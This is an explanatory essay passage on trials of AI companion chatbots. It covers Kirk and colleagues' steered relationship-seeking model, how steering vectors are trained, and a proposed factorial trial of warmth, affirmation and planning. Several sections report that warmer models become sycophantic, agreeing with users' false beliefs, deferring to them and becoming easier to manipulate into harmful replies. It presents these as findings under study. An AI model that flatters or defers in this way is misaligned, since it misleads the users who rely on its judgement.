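The researchers call falling liking combined with rising wanting "decoupled dependency". Nearly a quarter of participants had this profile, which is fewer than expected by chance. Wanting rose in 68.2 per cent of participants and liking fell in 42.5 per cent, so if the two trends were unrelated, 0.682 × 0.425 = 29 per cent would have shown both. The actual share was smaller because liking and wanting tended to move together.

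The sorting also ignores the size of a change. A person whose sadness rose by half a point and whose liking fell by half a point has the same profile as someone who thinks about the chatbot constantly but finds it boring. The statistical model estimates each person's trend in wanting from at most four answers and pulls uncertain trends towards the average trend, which was upward. Someone whose answers showed no clear pattern would therefore tend to count as wanting the AI more over time.

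These problems affect all the versions, so a difference between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. The researchers express it as a number needed to harm, the number of people who have to be exposed to something for one more of them to be harmed:

number needed to harm = 1/(risk with exposure − risk without it)

By the latest figure, one more person in every 23 had the profile with a relationship-seeking chatbot than with a relationship-avoiding one. That is a difference of 4.3 percentage points, such as between 21 people in 100 and about 25 in 100. The difference between emotional and political topics was the same size. When people discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot, one more in every 11 had the profile than when they discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one, a difference of 9.1 percentage points. This is about the sum of the two separate effects,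 so there is no sign that warmth and emotional topics strengthen each other's effect.

The figure of 23 is very imprecise. With about 800 people in each group and a little under a quarter of them having the profile, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about 0.2 to 8.5 percentage points, so the true number could be anywhere from 12 to several hundred. The same calculation for the combination gives a range of about 7 to 31.

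Kirk and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which assess a difference only in the predicted direction. When the difference is in that direction, the p-value is half that of a two-sided test. In the first version of the paper, the p-value for emotional topics was 0.037, but a two-sided test would have given 0.074, which is not significant. The results for relationship-seeking and for the combination would have been significant with either test. The researchers describe the analysis of profiles as exploratory.

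The researchers also compared the gap between each person's trends in wanting and liking, which avoids counting tiny changes. The gap was larger in the groups with relationship-seeking versions, emotional topics or both (d between 0.44 and 0.65). The separation of wanting from liking was modest in absolute terms, but it probably does not come only from how the researchers sorted people. Over the month, sadness rose by roughly 3 points more with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones.

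### Whether the profile is a harm

The phrase "number needed to harm" implies that the profile is harmful, which the trial did not establish. A stroke plainly harms a patient, but a user who finds a chatbot a bit less interesting than in the first week, and is a bit sorrier to lose it, may be no worse off, as many people feel this way about a colleague who is leaving.

Kirk and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that novelty also wears off in healthy relationships, but argue that people in those relationships come to feel better understood. Their participants felt less understood by the AI each week, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. This is a reasonable sign that the bond was not deepening in the usual way. But a shallow bond is not necessarily harmful, and relationship-seeking did not detectably worsen participants' average health.

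The summary of a talk by Gausen (2025), a researcher at the AI Security Institute, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, describes the same findings more dramatically than the paper does, referring to "addiction-like patterns". The paper notes that severe addiction involves carrying on despite harm, which the study did not observe. A review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots, described by Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, found that these bonds can matter to people but that the evidence does not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

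Julian De Freitas, who studies AI companions, disagrees about attachment. According to an article from Harvard, he argues that users of AI companions show all four signs of attachment that psychologists look for: staying close to someone, distress at losing them, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to get on with life. One of the studies cited involved only 14 Replika users, who had made the app part of their daily routine. People who choose such an app and keep using it are the most likely to be attached to it, so both sides could be right about different people.

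Some later findings resemble the pattern in the trial. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* followed 114 people for over a year and found that their self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20, while their positive attitudes to AI declined. But their negative attitudes declined as well, so they may have got used to AI. The study also had no comparison group, and AI changed a great deal in that time. Dependence is also hard to measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that existing questionnaires did not match people's own reports of being dependent.

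Researchers could test whether the profile is harmful by following people after the trial to see whether those who had it later used AI more, saw friends less or slept worse. Kirk and colleagues think the most likely harm is indirect, with chatbots taking time away from better activities. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing through reduced contact with people. This fits their view, but people may also turn to AI companions because they have lost touch with friends.

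### Short conversations that people were paid to have

Participants in this trial talked for only five to ten minutes a day, which may be too little to displace sleep or other activities the way talking to a companion until three in the morning does. However, *Always Want to Use it for Everything* found that feelings of dependence were associated with frequent and increasing use, but not with session length, so short daily conversations may be a better test of dependence than their length suggests.

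The researchers also decided when people talked and what kind of topic they discussed. A person who wants comfort after a bad day may get more from a chatbot than someone who has to find something personal to discuss at an assigned time. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) concludes that such support shifts people's preferences even when they have not chosen it. If so, a trial with assigned conversations could miss the benefits and still detect a growing wish for AI companionship, which is roughly what Kirk and colleagues found.

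The participants resembled the general population, so we can infer little from the averages about people in crisis. Participants with poorer social health at the start found the AI less engaging than others did but were more inclined to seek AI companionship afterwards. The researchers ran 104 tests of whether the combination of relationship-seeking and emotional topics affected some kinds of people more than others, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Detecting such differences takes a much larger sample than detecting an overall effect, so these results are only weak evidence that everyone is equally susceptible.

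The study also had no group without AI, so the warm and cold chatbots might both have helped people's health or both have harmed it. Zhao and colleagues made such a comparison by asking people to give up AI assistants for two weeks, but their experiment removed every feature at once. A trial could combine the two approaches by adding a randomly chosen group that answers the same questionnaires for the same pay and talks to no chatbot.

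Llama-3.1-70B was much smaller than the leading models at the time of the trial, and those models have since improved a great deal. A more capable chatbot might remember details of a user's life better or give better advice, and people might tire of it less quickly. Warmth might also start to put people off at a different strength, because a claim to have had a lovely weekend may be easier to accept, or more unsettling, from a model that is otherwise convincing.

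## What a controlled model and its trial would require

To learn what one behaviour does to people, researchers need a chatbot in which they can change that behaviour without changing anything else. Kirk and colleagues have come closest, and they tested their model at length before the main trial. The tests showed that researchers can control a behaviour quite precisely, but the warmer versions also agreed with users more, a problem that remains unsolved.

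### Keeping a behaviour where researchers set it

The behaviour needs a definition that raters can apply to a transcript without knowing which version of the chatbot produced it. A version's label is not enough, because it may not match how the chatbot behaves. In the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, the "engaging" voice gave fewer emotional cues than the text version. Kirk and colleagues wrote a scoring guide for relationship-seeking and asked 297 people to rate conversations on six scales, such as cold to warm and tool to friend. These ratings rose steadily with the strength of steering, while ratings of coherence did not fall significantly.

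The measure must also distinguish the behaviour from similar ones. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took Reddit comments telling someone they were in the wrong and had a language model rewrite them to acknowledge that person's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 per cent of cases, but common measures of sycophancy gave the rewritten comments much higher scores. Researchers who used these measures might therefore mistake a considerate chatbot for a sycophantic one, even if it told people they were wrong.

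Isley and colleagues prefer to test whether a model's verdict changes when the user has a stake in it. They describe each dispute twice, once as the user's own story and once neutrally in the third person. Suppose in 100 disputes the verdict is the same 80 times, kinder to the user in the first-person version 15 times and harsher 5 times. If each tie counts as half, the deference score is (15 + 40)/100 = 0.55, where 0.5 means no deference. Another option is a language-model judge that does not penalise warmth. *FIGS* (2026) tested one on 50 pairs of equally warm replies, where one reply in each pair agreed with the user without good reason. The judge sorted 48 of the pairs correctly.

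The difference between versions also has to last. In the donated ChatGPT histories, how much the chatbot agreed seemed to depend on what people wrote about, so users in different groups could gradually draw similar replies from their chatbots. Raters should therefore compare samples from the beginning and end of long conversations, and from the first and last weeks of the trial.

The model must not change during the trial, as Ash may have during the 16 months its study covered. Researchers can freeze an open model by keeping their own copy, but they must also freeze any other models it relies on. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o wrote the summaries that served as the steered model's memory.

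### Prompts, fine-tuning and steering

Researchers can change a chatbot's behaviour by giving it written instructions (a prompt), by training it further on examples (fine-tuning), or by adding a steering vector. Prompts take the least effort and work on any chatbot. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so each strength of a behaviour usually needs its own training run or saved version. A steering vector does not change the weights, and researchers can multiply it by any number to adjust the behaviour's strength.

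To compare steering with prompting, Kirk and colleagues wrote prompts that asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for matching levels of relationship-seeking. Another model then scored the replies from 1 to 10. Each unit of steering raised Llama's score by 2.39 points, while an equivalent step in the prompts raised GPT-4o's by 0.78 and Claude's by 1.83. The trial's coldest and warmest settings are two units apart, which amounts to a difference of about 4.8 points for Llama with steering, compared with 1.6 for GPT-4o and 3.7 for Claude with prompts.

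This comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model, because the researchers steered Llama and prompted the other two. Claude also did nearly as well, so prompts may be good enough for a trial that needs only two or three clearly different strengths.

Steering had a bigger advantage when users asked for a different style. The researchers simulated users who made such requests midway through a conversation, for example by asking the chatbot to talk to them like a close friend. The steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points on average, while the prompted models' scores moved by 3.9 to 4.5. Llama without the vector was about as easy to change as the prompted models, so the stability came from the vector.

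The people who most want a warm chatbot are the most likely to ask for one, so if lonely people in the cold group could talk their chatbot into being warm, the trial would lose much of its contrast for the people it is most important to study. The researchers ran this test at strengths of −1.5 and +1.5, beyond the range in the trial, and milder settings may be easier to override. The unsteered version in the middle had no such protection against users' requests, which is one reason the researchers based their main comparisons on the steered versions.

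### How paired replies produce a steering vector

The simplest way to make a steering vector is to record a model's activations for many warm replies and many cold ones, then subtract the cold average from the warm average. Kirk and colleagues instead adjusted the vector until it changed what the model was likely to write.

The researchers first had three language models write 5,510 test cases, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. Another model graded the cases, and the researchers kept the best 89 per cent. They split longer conversations at each of the chatbot's turns and continued them from both kinds of reply, so that the vector would work whatever the chatbot had said before. This gave 16,141 pairs, of which they set aside 245 for testing.

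For each pair, training measures how far the vector v shifts the model towards the warm reply:

shift = log[P(warm reply with v)/P(warm reply without v)] − log[P(cold reply with v)/P(cold reply without v)]

Here P is the probability that the model would write that reply. Training then changes v slightly to reduce this loss:

loss = −log[1/(1 + e^(−0.1 × shift))]

A vector that does nothing has a shift of zero and a loss of 0.693. If adding v doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one, the shift is log 2 + log 2 = 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.626. About half the time, at random, training instead subtracts v and rewards a shift towards the cold reply, which trains the same vector to work in both directions.

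The researchers trained 32 vectors for two sizes of Llama, inserting them at different layers. They chose one that changed relationship-seeking strongly without making the text much less coherent. A vector made for one model will not fit another with a different architecture. Even within one model, equal multipliers can have very different effects for different traits, so a trial with several vectors would have to match their strengths by rating the replies.

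### What else the vector changed

If the warm version were also cleverer, people might like it for its ability rather than its warmth. Kirk and colleagues tested their model on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, mathematics and safety. At steering strengths between −1 and +1, most scores stayed within 2 to 5 per cent of the unsteered model's.

These benchmarks do not show whether the warm replies were longer. Message length differed greatly between versions in the Farsi therapy trial, so researchers should measure it and match it where they can. They should also test each version's safety separately. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found that directions for personality traits may be partly entangled with a model's refusal of harmful requests. In its tests, this usually but not always made models safer.

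Sycophancy was the clear exception to the stable scores, rising from 36.9 per cent at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range, so the difference between its versions was probably smaller, but sycophancy rose with every increase in warmth. Some of the attachment the researchers attribute to relationship-seeking may therefore have come from sycophancy.

### Whether warmth itself makes models less reliable

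Fine-tuning can have the same side effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) reported in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* that warmer models made more mistakes and more often agreed with users' false beliefs. They trained five models on 3,667 chatbot replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound warmer without changing the content, according to the published version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

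The warm models gave wrong answers to factual and medical questions more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was about 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 when the user sounded sad. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 7.0 points. Three models trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style did about as well as the originals or better, so the researchers concluded that warmth caused the extra errors.

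Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that a cold style is not a neutral comparison. They trained three models on a larger set of similar conversations whose tone they left unchanged, and these models often deteriorated as much as the warm versions. For example, Llama's accuracy on questions about common falsehoods fell from 74 to 65 per cent with either kind of training. The training material itself can evidently make a model worse, and training the comparison model to be cold and concise might have hidden this effect.

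But this is weak evidence that warmth leaves sycophancy unchanged, because even before training the models resisted the user's opinion on fewer than 7 per cent of the test questions, so they had little room to get worse. In a further experiment with training data closer to the tests, all three models scored lower on honesty when trained to be warm everywhere than when they adapted their tone to the task (27 against 42 per cent, 22 against 51, and 55 against 62). The honesty test had only 125 items, so the smallest of these differences could easily be due to chance, but together they suggest that indiscriminate warmth itself reduces honesty.

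A trial that uses fine-tuning should therefore train every version, including the neutral one, in the same way on the same conversations, changing only the style. It should also repeat the safety tests afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, but *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training makes models easier to manipulate into harmful replies.

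### Attempts to separate warmth from agreement

Steering one trait also changes another if their directions in the model's activations overlap. Suppose the directions for warmth and affirmation have a correlation of 0.6. Subtracting one unit of the affirmation direction then also lowers warmth by 0.6 units. To lower affirmation by one unit without changing warmth, researchers can subtract 1.56 units of the affirmation direction and add 0.94 units of the warmth direction. Affirmation then changes by −1.56 + 0.6 × 0.94 ≈ −1, and warmth by 0.94 − 0.6 × 1.56 ≈ 0.

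This works in theory, but the model's behaviour may not match the geometry. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, used a related change of coordinates to make a small, older Llama model less sycophantic and warmer at the same time. The table gives the model's scores in per cent.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
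| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth, ordinary vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth, separated vectors | 51.5 | 42.0 to 43.0 |

Reducing sycophancy lowered the model's warmth by 35 points, and the new method recovered less than half of that loss, so the model ended up colder than it began even though the researchers were trying to make it warmer. Other work on steering has found similar problems. *PERSONA* (2026) found that making a model more nervous also made it somewhat more careless, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that some pairs of traits interfere with each other when researchers steer both.

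Some behaviours are easier to separate. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) steered praise, agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones. In the largest model they steered, changing agreement with false claims by 17 percentage points moved the other behaviours by only about 1 point. But they mostly used arithmetic and simple facts, where it is clear whether a claim is true. They did not test emotional validation, which probably overlaps more with warmth.

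The most promising method so far uses two steps instead of vectors. Isley and colleagues had a model form its judgement first, then rewrite its reply in a more considerate style without changing the judgement. Simply telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more considerate raised its deference score from 0.47 to 0.56. The two-step method raised it only to 0.48 and still made the replies much more considerate. Results for Gemini 3.7 Flash were similar.

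This is good evidence that a model can be considerate without being deferential, at least in single replies about who was at fault. Avoiding deference is harder in a conversation, because the user can argue back and the model has to judge the matter again at each turn. Warmth can also include more than considerate disagreement, such as affection, jokes and claims to have feelings.

### A trial of warmth, affirmation and planning

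Suppose researchers want to know whether warmth, affirmation or concrete planning helps people who bring personal problems to a chatbot. Each component can be present or absent, so there are eight possible versions of the chatbot, few enough to build them all. Here is how the four versions without planning might reply to the woman whose colleague took credit for her work.

| | Independent judgement | Affirmation |
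|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | There may be another explanation. Resigning now would be premature. | You have read the situation correctly. Resigning is the right decision. |
| Warm tone | I'm so sorry, that must have hurt. There may be another explanation, though, and I'd hate for you to resign too soon. | I'm so sorry, that must have hurt. You have read the situation correctly, and resigning is the right decision. |

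The other four versions would help her decide what to write down tonight and when to see her manager. To keep the replies equally long, the versions without planning could include general information about workplace disputes instead.

Before the trial, raters would check that each switch changes only its own behaviour. Suppose the warmth switch raises rated warmth by 4 points but also raises rated affirmation by 1, while the affirmation switch raises only affirmation, by 4. If switching on affirmation makes users 0.4 points less willing to apologise and warmth itself has no effect, warmth will appear to make them 0.1 points less willing. Because the trial also varies affirmation separately, researchers could estimate the effect of the extra affirmation and subtract it, provided that affirmation's effect is proportional to its strength.

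Detecting a main effect of d = 0.2 takes about 785 people in total, and detecting an interaction of that size takes about 3,140. A rare harm takes more. Suppose that 1 per cent of people have a mental health crisis without affirmation and 2 per cent have one with it. The number needed in each group, for 80 per cent power, is:

n = 7.84 × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98]/(0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

Half of the participants would get an affirming version, so the trial would need about 4,600 people across its eight versions. That sample is more than enough to estimate the main effects and interactions. It would also leave room for a third, moderate level of warmth, in case attachment peaks there as it did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

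The trial also needs a group without a study chatbot. This group would need about 1,200 people for the trial to detect an average doubling of the rare harm across the eight versions. They could still use ChatGPT at home, so the researchers would have to ask every group about chatbot use outside the study. If a fifth of all participants dropped out, the trial would have to recruit about 7,250 people, more than three times as many as the month-long steering trial.

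Watkins and Newbold recommend factorial trials for building more efficient treatments from the components that work. The next trial could combine the helpful components in one chatbot and compare it with an ordinary one.

### Counting harm and deciding when to stop

The average score can improve even when some users get worse. If 90 out of 100 users improve by 2 points on a depression questionnaire and 10 get worse by 6, the average improvement is (90 × 2 − 10 × 6)/100 = 1.2 points. The trial should therefore also count how many people get worse by an amount fixed in advance, such as 5 points on the PHQ-9, and compare the counts with those in the group that had no chatbot.

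The researchers should measure outcomes again three and six months after the chatbot is withdrawn. People who made concrete plans may need time to carry them out, and someone who resigned on a chatbot's encouragement may regret it only after months without work. A later survey could also show whether people who used the affirming versions looked for a similar chatbot afterwards.

The trial needs rules for stopping early. An independent committee could compare the groups while the trial is running, but each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm. If two versions are equally safe and the committee tests them five times at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14 per cent. The researchers could set stricter thresholds for the early checks. They might reasonably accept more false alarms about harm than about benefit, because missing a real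 harm would hurt participants, which is worse than losing what the rest of the trial would have shown.

The trial also needs a stopping rule for individual participants. A participant who reports thoughts of suicide, for example, should hear from a clinician promptly and perhaps stop using the chatbot. This will prevent some of the crises that the trial was meant to count, so the researchers should count each intervention as an outcome. They should also keep these people in their original groups for the analysis. Otherwise, the most harmful version could look safe because the people it harmed were no longer counted.

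### Assigning people to a suspected harm

Cheng and colleagues found that affirmation made people less willing to apologise, so it may be wrong to give it to people in an experiment. One argument for allowing it is that many people already receive it, because companies release agreeable chatbots without knowing their long-term effects. A trial with informed volunteers and a clinician on call may be safer than ordinary use.

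That argument justifies exposing people to what they would meet anyway, but not to something stronger. Researchers could largely avoid the problem by recruiting people who already use an affirming chatbot and randomly assigning half of them to a less affirming one. Nobody would get more affirmation than before. However, the results would apply only to existing users, who may have chosen that chatbot because it suits them.

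Consent is also difficult, because people who know exactly what is being tested may discount the flattery. Researchers could tell everyone that the versions differ in how readily they agree, without revealing who has which, and explain the rest afterwards. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a conversation and report harm, weekly educational material and a full explanation at the end. Participants used the button only for technical problems, and 93 per cent said they had enjoyed the study. These results suggest that the conversations caused little distress, but they don't rule out other harms, since people can enjoy a chatbot that is bad for them.

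The people most likely to be harmed are the hardest to include in a trial. If it excludes everyone who has recently been suicidal, it can't show whether affirmation is dangerous for them. Researchers could begin with people at low risk and admit those at higher risk only if the early results look safe and clinicians can monitor them closely.

### Who can run the trial

Outside researchers can't steer the leading commercial models, because adding a vector requires access to a model's internal activations. Their fine-tuning options are also limited. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's public service, they could adjust the learning rate only indirectly, so they couldn't give the warm and cold versions identical settings. Isley and colleagues considered fine-tuning through public interfaces infeasible for the closed models they tested. Outsiders can still use prompts and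 two-step rewriting, as Isley and colleagues did, but the company may change or withdraw the model before a long trial ends.

The companies could run a much better trial, with a frozen copy of a current model and full control over its behaviour. But they have a commercial interest in the result, especially if the version users enjoy most turns out to harm them. It would be reasonable for a company to host the model while independent researchers publish the plan in advance, assign the participants, hold the outcome data and decide what to publish.

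Without such an arrangement, researchers have to study an open model and judge whether the results carry over. Some evidence suggests they do. The link between warmth and sycophancy appeared in models ranging in size from 8 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, and asking two much newer models to be more considerate also made them more deferential. But the newer models showed almost no deference on this measure before they were asked, so the same increase in warmth might bring less agreement than it did in Llama.

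Users may react differently to two models even when the models behave similarly. A user might ignore affirmation from a chatbot that keeps misunderstanding her but trust it from one that gives excellent advice. Researchers could test this by giving people either an open model or a leading commercial one for a week, with each model set to one of two levels of affirmation that raters had matched across the two models. If affirmation had a similar effect with both, there would be more reason to expect the open model's long-term results to apply to the commercial one.
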